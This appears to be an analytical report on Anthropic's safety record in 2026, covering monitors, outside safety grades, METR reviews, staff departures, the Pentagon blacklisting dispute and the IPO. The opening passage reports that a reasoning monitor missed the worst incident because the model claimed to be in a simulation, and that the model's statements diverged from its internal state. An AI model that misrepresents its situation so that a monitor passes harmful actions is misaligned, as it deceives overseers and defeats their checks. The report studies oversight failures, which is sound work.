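| Security filters on the public model Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Filters on autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards | Would have caught two and missed the worst |

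The last result is the most worrying. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor, itself an AI system, accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed. A monitor that relies on a model's reasoning can therefore fail when that reasoning is distorted. The other results are reassuring, although Anthropic ran the test itself and already knew what the monitors had to find.

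Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model's internal activity means, may eventually offer a way around the problem by letting researchers check that activity instead of relying on what the model writes. When Anthropic applied it to the worst incident, it found only weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

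Such weak evidence can support other findings, but it is not enough to base a safeguard on. For now, Anthropic has to manage powerful models that it only partly understands.

Monitors also protect people only if they are switched on. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters affected about 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record-keeping that would have revealed the problem. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers. Preventing the gap required someone to check the setting rather than an advance in alignment.

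### How outsiders grade the labs

The Future of Life Institute's Index, published in July, is the broadest comparison of the labs' safety work. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, and seven experts then graded each area from A to F and gave written reasons. The three labs that began with a safety mission came first:

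| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | C+ | C | C |

OpenAI narrowly led on risk assessment, and Anthropic led in every other category. Meta received a D+ overall, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The ranking supports Anthropic's claim to be more careful than its competitors and makes it hard to argue that the safety label means nothing.

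The Index has weaknesses as a measurement. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and readers see only the average of their grades. Companies that publish more give the panel more to credit. Some of the experts are also campaigners. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which employs Anthropic's critic Nathan Calvin. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Anthropic or OpenAI disclosed the summer's incidents, so the grades don't reflect them.

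Even if the ranking is right, the best of nine companies may still be unsafe. On the Index's American grading scale, where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic's D+ for existential safety is worth 1.3. That is 0.3 points ahead of Google DeepMind and 2.7 short of an A. The experts called the industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate", and objected to its reliance on interpretability and monitoring because "detection is not prevention". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

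A customer choosing between chatbots can reasonably use the ranking. It is less useful for deciding whether anybody should build the next model, which requires knowing how likely that model is to cause a disaster. METR's reviews come closer to providing this information because they assess the danger from particular models rather than comparing companies.

METR reviewed two parts of the Risk Report that Anthropic published in August. The first concerned misalignment, whose risk rating Anthropic had just raised from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They based it only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it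 removed nothing. According to Mowshowitz, they doubted the method but agreed that the risk was low.

The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November and drew on far more of Anthropic's private data. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

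OpenAI, Google and Meta have had less scrutiny of this kind. All three took part with Anthropic in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. But Anthropic has since given METR access to more of its records, so outsiders know more about its failures than about its rivals'. A lab that allowed no outside review could look safer because nobody had found any problems.

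METR's conclusion is the best outside evidence that last summer's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it covers only those models. The next conclusion will be harder to reach because Anthropic's models now score so high on its best tests of automated research that the tests can no longer measure how much more capable a new model is.

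## How the dispute affects hiring and staff

When tests can no longer measure how capable a new model is, a lab has to rely more on the judgement of the people who build it. Few people can do that work, and many of them care about its purpose, so the dispute over whether a lab deserves its reputation also affects who will agree to work there.

### What a researcher is worth

A good researcher is valuable because a lab applies each improvement across a very large computing budget. An idea that made Anthropic's research computing 1% more efficient would have saved it about $97 million in the first half of 2026. Pay has risen as a result, and in the summer of 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth $100 million or more. Amodei said many people at Anthropic had turned Meta down, and that he had refused to raise individual salaries to match its offers.

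Anthropic employees who turned down money elsewhere could still have stayed for financial reasons if they expected the company's value to rise. They already held shares, and investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. Turning down money is still better evidence of someone's motives than anything they say in an interview.

Most of Anthropic's staff also joined after it had become a commercial success. Fortune reported that the company had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 and about 2,300 roughly two years later, so more than nine in ten had joined in between. Many of the newcomers work in sales, customer support and marketing. The founders' reasons for starting the company are a poor guide to why these people joined.

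### What the figures on movement show

The best-known figures on movement between labs come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public data. In May 2025 it reported that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

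Anthropic's retention figure is based on few people. Anyone who had completed two years by early 2025 must have joined by early 2023, when the company had fewer than 200 employees. In a group of 150, chance could easily move the figure by six points in either direction. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind could therefore be due to chance, although its lead over OpenAI is probably too large for that.

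The ratios are harder to interpret because the companies differ in size. If one lab has 1,000 engineers, another has 200, and 2% of each lab's engineers move to the other every year, 20 people go one way and four go the other. That is a ratio of five to one, even though engineers don't prefer either lab. If SignalFire counted people rather than rates, size could explain much of what it found. A fast-growing company also has more vacancies, and its shares may have more room to rise. Contracts can also limit moves. Google DeepMind has held some British staff to clauses that stop them working for a competitor for up to a year, while California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce such clauses.

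The figures do show that Anthropic was an attractive employer in early 2025. To find out how much its mission contributed, someone would have to check which offer people took when they had similar ones from two labs. The labs know this about their own candidates but don't publish it.

### Whether someone who fears AI should join

Critics say that safety-focused labs attract people who are worried about AI and then put them to work developing it. Some writers on AI safety forums think Anthropic does more damage than OpenAI in this respect. They argue that its recruits might otherwise have been the industry's most forceful opponents, but have reasons to keep quiet once they have shares and friends at the company.

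A common reply is that the lab would have filled the job anyway, so a recruit adds only the difference between their work and the runner-up's. If the runner-up would have achieved 90% as much, the recruit speeds up the lab by only a tenth of one researcher's work and gains a voice inside it. This reply is weakest for the people labs most want to hire. When very few people can do a job, the runner-up is much worse, so the recruit adds much more. Labs would be unlikely to pay so much for people they could easily replace.

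The better argument for joining is that staff can influence decisions and learn things they couldn't elsewhere. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees signed a letter against an AI contract with the Pentagon and some resigned, Google let the contract lapse. That influence didn't last, since Google dropped its pledge on weapons seven years later. Expertise may last longer. Alexander mentions Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI with Amodei and left in 2021 to found an alignment research nonprofit, where METR began as a project.

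One employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 has described listing grounds for quitting, before starting and again when major policies appeared, to guard against being co-opted. The list included a severe or wilful breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, misleading the public about it, and abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. The employee also resolved not to treat pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep silent.

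Written limits help because people who adjust to each small change may not notice how much they have come to accept. But a limit tied to a company's policy changes whenever the policy does. For example, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment without breaching its policy. A firmer limit would describe specific conduct, such as training a model with a particular dangerous ability before the company can protect the model's weights from state-backed thieves.

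### OpenAI in 2024

Several prominent people left OpenAI in 2024, and newspapers often described them as a single exodus over safety. Their stated reasons varied:

| Who left | Stated reason | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached AGI | Founded the AI Futures Project |
| Ilya Sutskever, May | Made no public complaint, and said he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI | Founded a rival lab, Safe Superintelligence |
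| Jan Leike, May | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Joined Anthropic |
| John Schulman, August | Wanted to concentrate on alignment, and said OpenAI had supported that work | Joined Anthropic, and left after about six months |
| Miles Brundage, October | Wanted to publish freely, and thought no frontier lab was ready for AGI | Independent policy research |

Only Kokotajlo and Leike directly accused OpenAI of neglecting safety. The others might have had private complaints, and the company's contracts gave departing staff a strong reason not to voice them.

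In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused, as Kokotajlo did, could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were most of their wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, though the threat alone could have kept people quiet. Within days the company released former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

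Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. That July, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong wrote that Anthropic had also asked some people to sign secret promises of this kind. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that anyone who had signed one was free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear. The silence of people who left either company before mid-2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were content.

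California's SB 53 has since given legal protection to employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but only if their job is to assess or manage such dangers. It would probably not have protected a researcher who trains models, and it doesn't protect people who take their concerns to the public.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the AI industry. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

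According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought Anthropic's safety work was inadequate given the pressure around it, though he didn't accuse the company of faking it. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone to build such systems. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He added that people sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead.

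His complaint about Anthropic is therefore mostly a prediction, as he had only four months to observe how the company makes decisions. Giving up the shares is evidence that he meant it. His OpenAI shares would have been a conflict of interest if he had criticised only Anthropic, but he criticised both companies.

Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke up. Hubinger, who stayed, and Coxon, who left, hold much the same view of the danger and the state of the research, but they disagree about whether working at a lab is still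 a reasonable response.

Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, to much less effect. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic, left with a letter about the constant pressure to set aside what matters most. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counts about 1 million views for Sharma's announcement, 6 million for Leike's and 169 million for Coxon's, and attributes the difference to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon wrote. The newsletter Interconnects is more sceptical, suggesting that public unease had been growing for some time and that "fear sells". Both explanations could be right. Hubinger's reply is some evidence that Anthropic's staff can speak frankly, although it was prompted by somebody else's resignation.

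Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Coxon rejected Amodei's account of how far his concerns were about Anthropic in particular, and there is some evidence for both views. Coxon mainly objects to an industry-wide race, but in his first post he wrote that Anthropic was "locked in a race to get there first".

Coxon and Amodei also differ about the remedy. Coxon wrote that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", but four days later Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon did not want a private company to launch the last stage of AI development, and in September the only step Amodei could promise was one that Anthropic would carry out itself. paddo concludes that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing and that his agreement changed nothing. That was fair for the first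 week, but by the end of November Anthropic had postponed a training run and Amodei had asked for a law letting the government block models. He had moved some way toward Coxon's position on who should decide, but much less on whether to stop.

### The employees' letter

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

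The signatories asked for the means to slow down, a smaller request than Coxon's. The request is still important, because a company or country that can't check whether its rivals have slowed has little reason to slow down itself. Employees could sign whether they wanted a halt tomorrow or thought a slowdown might never be necessary.

The letter may have helped bring about the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that August, and Amodei borrowed its title for his September essay and linked to it. The letter was much gentler than the one in which OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023. The 2026 signatories addressed the government rather than their employers and made no threat. The number of signatures shows that many worried employees are willing to sign their names to a public request, but not that they would oppose their employer on something it wanted badly.

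### Whether safety groups depend on the labs

People outside the labs may also feel unable to speak freely. Dan Hendrycks, who organised the MisAnthropic Statement, says some safety groups supported it in private but were afraid to sign. He doesn't name them, so outsiders can't check the claim, and he has an interest of his own because he has advised Musk's xAI. But the ties that could cause such fear are well documented.

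Two of the largest donors to AI safety, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, advised Moskovitz to invest. At the time, Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, the foundation that gave away much of Moskovitz's fortune. He and Joe Carlsmith, who also worked at the foundation, now work at Anthropic.

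Tallinn defends investing in AI companies and spending the proceeds on safety. He argues that founders like Anthropic's could easily have raised the money elsewhere, and that his giving grows with his wealth and is most needed if AI advances quickly. Grants through the fund that distributes much of his money rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. He accepts that investing can look like approval. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because of how it might look, and partly because he feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

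Employees' donations may soon matter more than donations from either investor. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. If, for example, staff gave $5 billion over ten years and a fifth of it went to AI safety, safety groups would receive $100 million a year, more than twice what Tallinn's fund gave in 2024.

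Such donors can influence a group without threatening it. A group that depends on them would lose a little if its criticism lowered Anthropic's share price, but it could lose all its funding if the donors took offence and gave to somebody else. Staff at the safety groups have similar worries, because a young researcher at a nonprofit may want to apply to Anthropic next year. Even evaluators that refuse payment, like METR, need the labs' permission to see unreleased models and private records.

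Some groups still criticise Anthropic openly, including Encode and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and METR has publicly faulted one of its Risk Reports. A group could also have declined to sign Hendrycks's statement because it thought Anthropic was the best of the labs, or because it didn't want to appear beside accelerationists. Hendrycks may well be right about some groups, but only they know why they didn't sign. They could make their silence easier to interpret by publishing how much of their income comes from people who own shares in the labs, and how many of their former staff now work there.

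## How the dispute affects customers, governments and rivals

A safety group may keep quiet about a lab to protect its funding, but a business customer can buy from a competitor. Sales are therefore a better guide to whether a reputation for safety makes or loses money.

Anthropic's commercial success is only weak evidence that safety attracts customers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. The two explanations overlap, because businesses want predictable models and some safety training helps make them so. But Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to more ordinary causes: customers disliked several new Claude models, Fable 5 had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

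One large customer, the US military, did care about Anthropic's limits, and wanted them removed.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

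That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms already permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, and it agreed to remove most of the remaining restrictions. It kept two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons, an objection that better models might remove. On surveillance, it argued that the law had not anticipated AI. For example, an agency could keep a promise to obey the law and still buy records of people's movements, then use AI to combine millions of them into a profile of each person.

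Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model, so it was asking the Pentagon for a promise it could not check.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

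Amodei refused on 26 February, after offering several times to help the military move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. His under secretary, Emil Michael, had written the memo justifying it. The morning after the signing, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract with the comment "I think we are very close here".

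### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models for classified work. It accepted the wording about all lawful purposes but said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third against high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI would run the models on its own cloud systems with its own filters, and staff with security clearance would stay involved. The contract also cited the surveillance and weapons rules then in force, so that a later change in the law would not loosen its limits.

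Critics replied that the deal's restrictions mostly banned what was already illegal. The published wording stopped the AI from independently directing weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. Altman soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys.

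In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone. Anthropic's written limits were clearer, but OpenAI may have more practical control because it runs the filters and can see more of what its models do. Outsiders would need the full contract and a record of what the filters block to tell which arrangement would restrain the military more.

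Google reportedly signed its own classified agreement in April, covering any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly included language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto a lawful operation. Neither company insisted on the unconditional limits that had led to Anthropic losing its place.

### Two laws, two courts and opposite results

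Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts:

| | Section 3252, a procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
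| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but it offered no evidence that this was possible. Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. Lin accepted that the military may choose its own suppliers, but she struck down the wider penalties, including the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

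Several groups had filed briefs before her in support of Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic*. Microsoft had a business reason, since its military products relied on Anthropic's. Twenty-two former military leaders and officials argued that Congress had written the law to deal with foreign adversaries, and civil liberties groups said the government was trying to compel speech. The most telling brief came from 37 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Although their employers stood to gain Anthropic's contracts, they wrote in a personal capacity that researchers widely shared its technical concerns.

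The appeals court in Washington applied the broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, so it could make a future version refuse tasks that the military considers lawful and necessary. The Pentagon couldn't avoid this by keeping an old version forever. Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

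Judge Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", and she read it as covering deception but not a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms. Her reading seems better. Under the majority's reading, a drone maker that openly limited how its product could be used might count as a threat to national security. The Pentagon can still reasonably worry about depending on a supplier that may disagree with it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a group aligned with Trump, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty this creates. This concern is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin had said the Pentagon could do.

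On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse expected the court to agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

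The rest of the government has been less consistent. The National Security Agency reportedly began using Claude Mythos in April, while the Pentagon was still calling Anthropic, its maker, a security risk. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist in September after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

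### What the refusal cost

The lost $200 million agreement was worth a little over two days' revenue at the rate Anthropic was earning in the first half of 2026. The designation threatened much more because it frightened other customers. In March the company told the court in San Francisco that more than 100 business customers had raised concerns, and that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by billions. By September it said it had lost billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Even after Lin's ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported that lawyers were advising contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

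The public reacted the other way. Claude reached the top of Apple's American app chart on 28 February, and the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often that day as the day before. This was a real gain for Anthropic but a small loss for OpenAI, which had just reported more than 900 million weekly users.

Judging by its total revenue, Anthropic does not appear to be in trouble. Mowshowitz reports $16.8 billion for the third quarter, up 45% from the second. Combined with the first-half figure, this implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly sales more than tripled in the two quarters after the designation. Anthropic may still have lost billions in sales, but demand for its models was strong enough that the loss does not show in the total. A lab with a weaker product might not have survived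 the same decision, and the dispute may make other suppliers less willing to set limits.

### Restrictions that also help the business

The Pentagon contract cost Anthropic money. Some of its other restrictions hamper competitors as well, which makes the reasons for them harder to judge:

| Restriction | Stated reason | Commercial benefit | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service to firms controlled from China | Beijing could force them to share data or help its military | Chinese AI developers lose a good tool | It punishes ownership, whatever the firm does |
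| Action against distillation | Copied models may lack safeguards | Fewer cheap imitations of Claude | Anthropic also trained on other people's work without permission |
| Limits on rivals and outside tools | Rivals should not build AI with Claude, and outside tools cause faults | Customers stay with Anthropic's own products | Users lose tools they rely on, often at short notice |

Anthropic extended its ban on Chinese customers in September 2025 to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in a country it does not serve. A Singaporean accounting firm with a Chinese parent would lose Claude even if it had nothing to do with AI or the military. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue. That is a high price for a purely commercial tactic, although the ban also helps Anthropic's standing with politicians who worry about China.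 OpenAI and Google don't officially offer their main AI services in mainland China either.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs do it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can use it to copy abilities that were expensive to develop. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of these, less than 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek.

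The safety argument against distillation has some merit, because a developer can copy Claude's programming skill without its refusals, then release the result for anyone to download. But a Chinese model that became equally capable by other means would be just as dangerous. The argument therefore depends on how much distillation speeds up development, which Anthropic's count of exchanges does not measure. Elon Musk and others also found Anthropic's complaint hypocritical because the company had recently settled with authors over pirated books. Their criticism weakens Anthropic's moral case but doesn't excuse the use of fake accounts.

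Safety explains much less about the limits on access to Claude. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a programming tool, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI for breaking Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing products, though it said it would still allow access for safety tests. OpenAI called the decision disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

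In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside programming tools that had been using its flat-rate subscriptions by imitating its own tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said the tools caused faults it could not trace. The tools also let heavy users avoid paying for each request, so any company might have blocked them. When Anthropic restricted AI development on Fable 5 that June, it told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a ban on building competing systems was standard across the industry. That is a fair business defence of the ban, but it doesn't show that the ban makes anyone safer.

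### How rivals use the argument

Anthropic's caution also creates openings for its competitors. Two months before Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and offered it to vetted American companies. OpenAI therefore had a product to sell to scientists whose work Fable 5 blocked. Looser limits can attract dangerous customers too, such as the group that took its chikungunya request to another company's model.

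During the Super Bowl in February 2026, Anthropic ran commercials in which an assistant interrupts personal advice to promote a product. They didn't name ChatGPT, but OpenAI had recently announced that it would show advertisements to some users. Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest" because OpenAI had promised to keep advertising separate from answers. He also said Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people. The campaign used Anthropic's reputation for being trustworthy without mentioning catastrophe, which is probably the easiest way to sell safety to the public.

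In November the argument turned to who should make decisions once AI is more capable than people. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

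Amodei told Newsweek that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

The report and the denial are compatible, since employees can hold views that the company has not adopted. Amodei's distinction is useful but hard to apply to cases in between. When a hospital lets AI choose treatments, the AI is completing tasks, but if every hospital did so and doctors stopped checking, people would have given up a good deal of control without anyone deciding that they should. Anthropic says in its stock market filing that its models already write a large share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including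 safety research (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). OpenAI and Meta also use AI to build AI, so a general statement in favour of human control doesn't distinguish Anthropic from them.

### What Anthropic told investors

That filing, the S-1 of 26 October 2026, had to disclose to buyers what could make the shares lose value. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks. The risk section runs to nearly 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

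Anthropic listed several ways safety could reduce its profits, besides the regulation it supports. Any safety controversy, "whether actual or perceived", could seriously damage the business. The dispute with the Pentagon could harm its reputation however the courts rule. A catastrophe caused by AI might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover.

In a passage that Lansing quotes, Anthropic says regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny of it than of "less transparent competitors". If that is right, a lab can reduce its legal risk by looking for fewer problems or publishing less about them. That would be a reason to require every frontier lab to report the same things, so that no lab draws extra scrutiny for being open.

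Anthropic also admits in the filing that its models may improve faster than its ability to make them safe. But Mowshowitz's complaint that the filing plays down the danger has some basis. Its sentence on existential risk says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns, but not whether Anthropic shares them. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. A buyer who read only the prospectus would not learn that the chief executive considered the danger so likely.

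Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that a public benefit corporation is really tested when the public benefit becomes costly. The Pentagon's ultimatum was such a test, and Anthropic passed it while its shares were still private. Its founders kept enough votes to make the same choice again, even if the new shareholders object.

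State officials can add to these risks. OpenAI was preparing its own share sale when the coalition of 15 states demanded more openness about its safeguards, after its experimental model broke into other companies' networks. A company must tell potential buyers about serious legal disputes, so a safety failure that draws in state attorneys general can make its shares harder to sell.

### The share sale

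Critics left protest messages outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 18 November, the day the MisAnthropic Statement appeared. Combs (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* that they complained the company had retreated from its promises on regulation.

Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. The price rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Fortune reported that the shares fell below $83 within a week but were about 45% above that price by 4 December.

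The criticism didn't stop investors from buying shares, but their purchases are weak evidence of what they think about safety. Someone who takes the danger of extinction seriously can still consider the shares a good investment. Suppose an investor expects a share to be worth $100 in a year and the same money in bonds to be worth $87, provided there is no catastrophe. If the investor also sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe that makes all property worthless, the expected values fall to $90 and $78.30, so the share is still about 15% better. Refusing to buy it would not protect the investor either, unless the refusal made the catastrophe less likely.

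Investors do have a financial reason to care about smaller failures, such as a cyberattack traced to Claude or another government ban, because these would hurt Anthropic's shares but leave their other investments intact. But the share price also reflects expectations about revenue, computing costs and competition, so investors who feared extinction could have paid the same $83 as those who thought the idea absurd.
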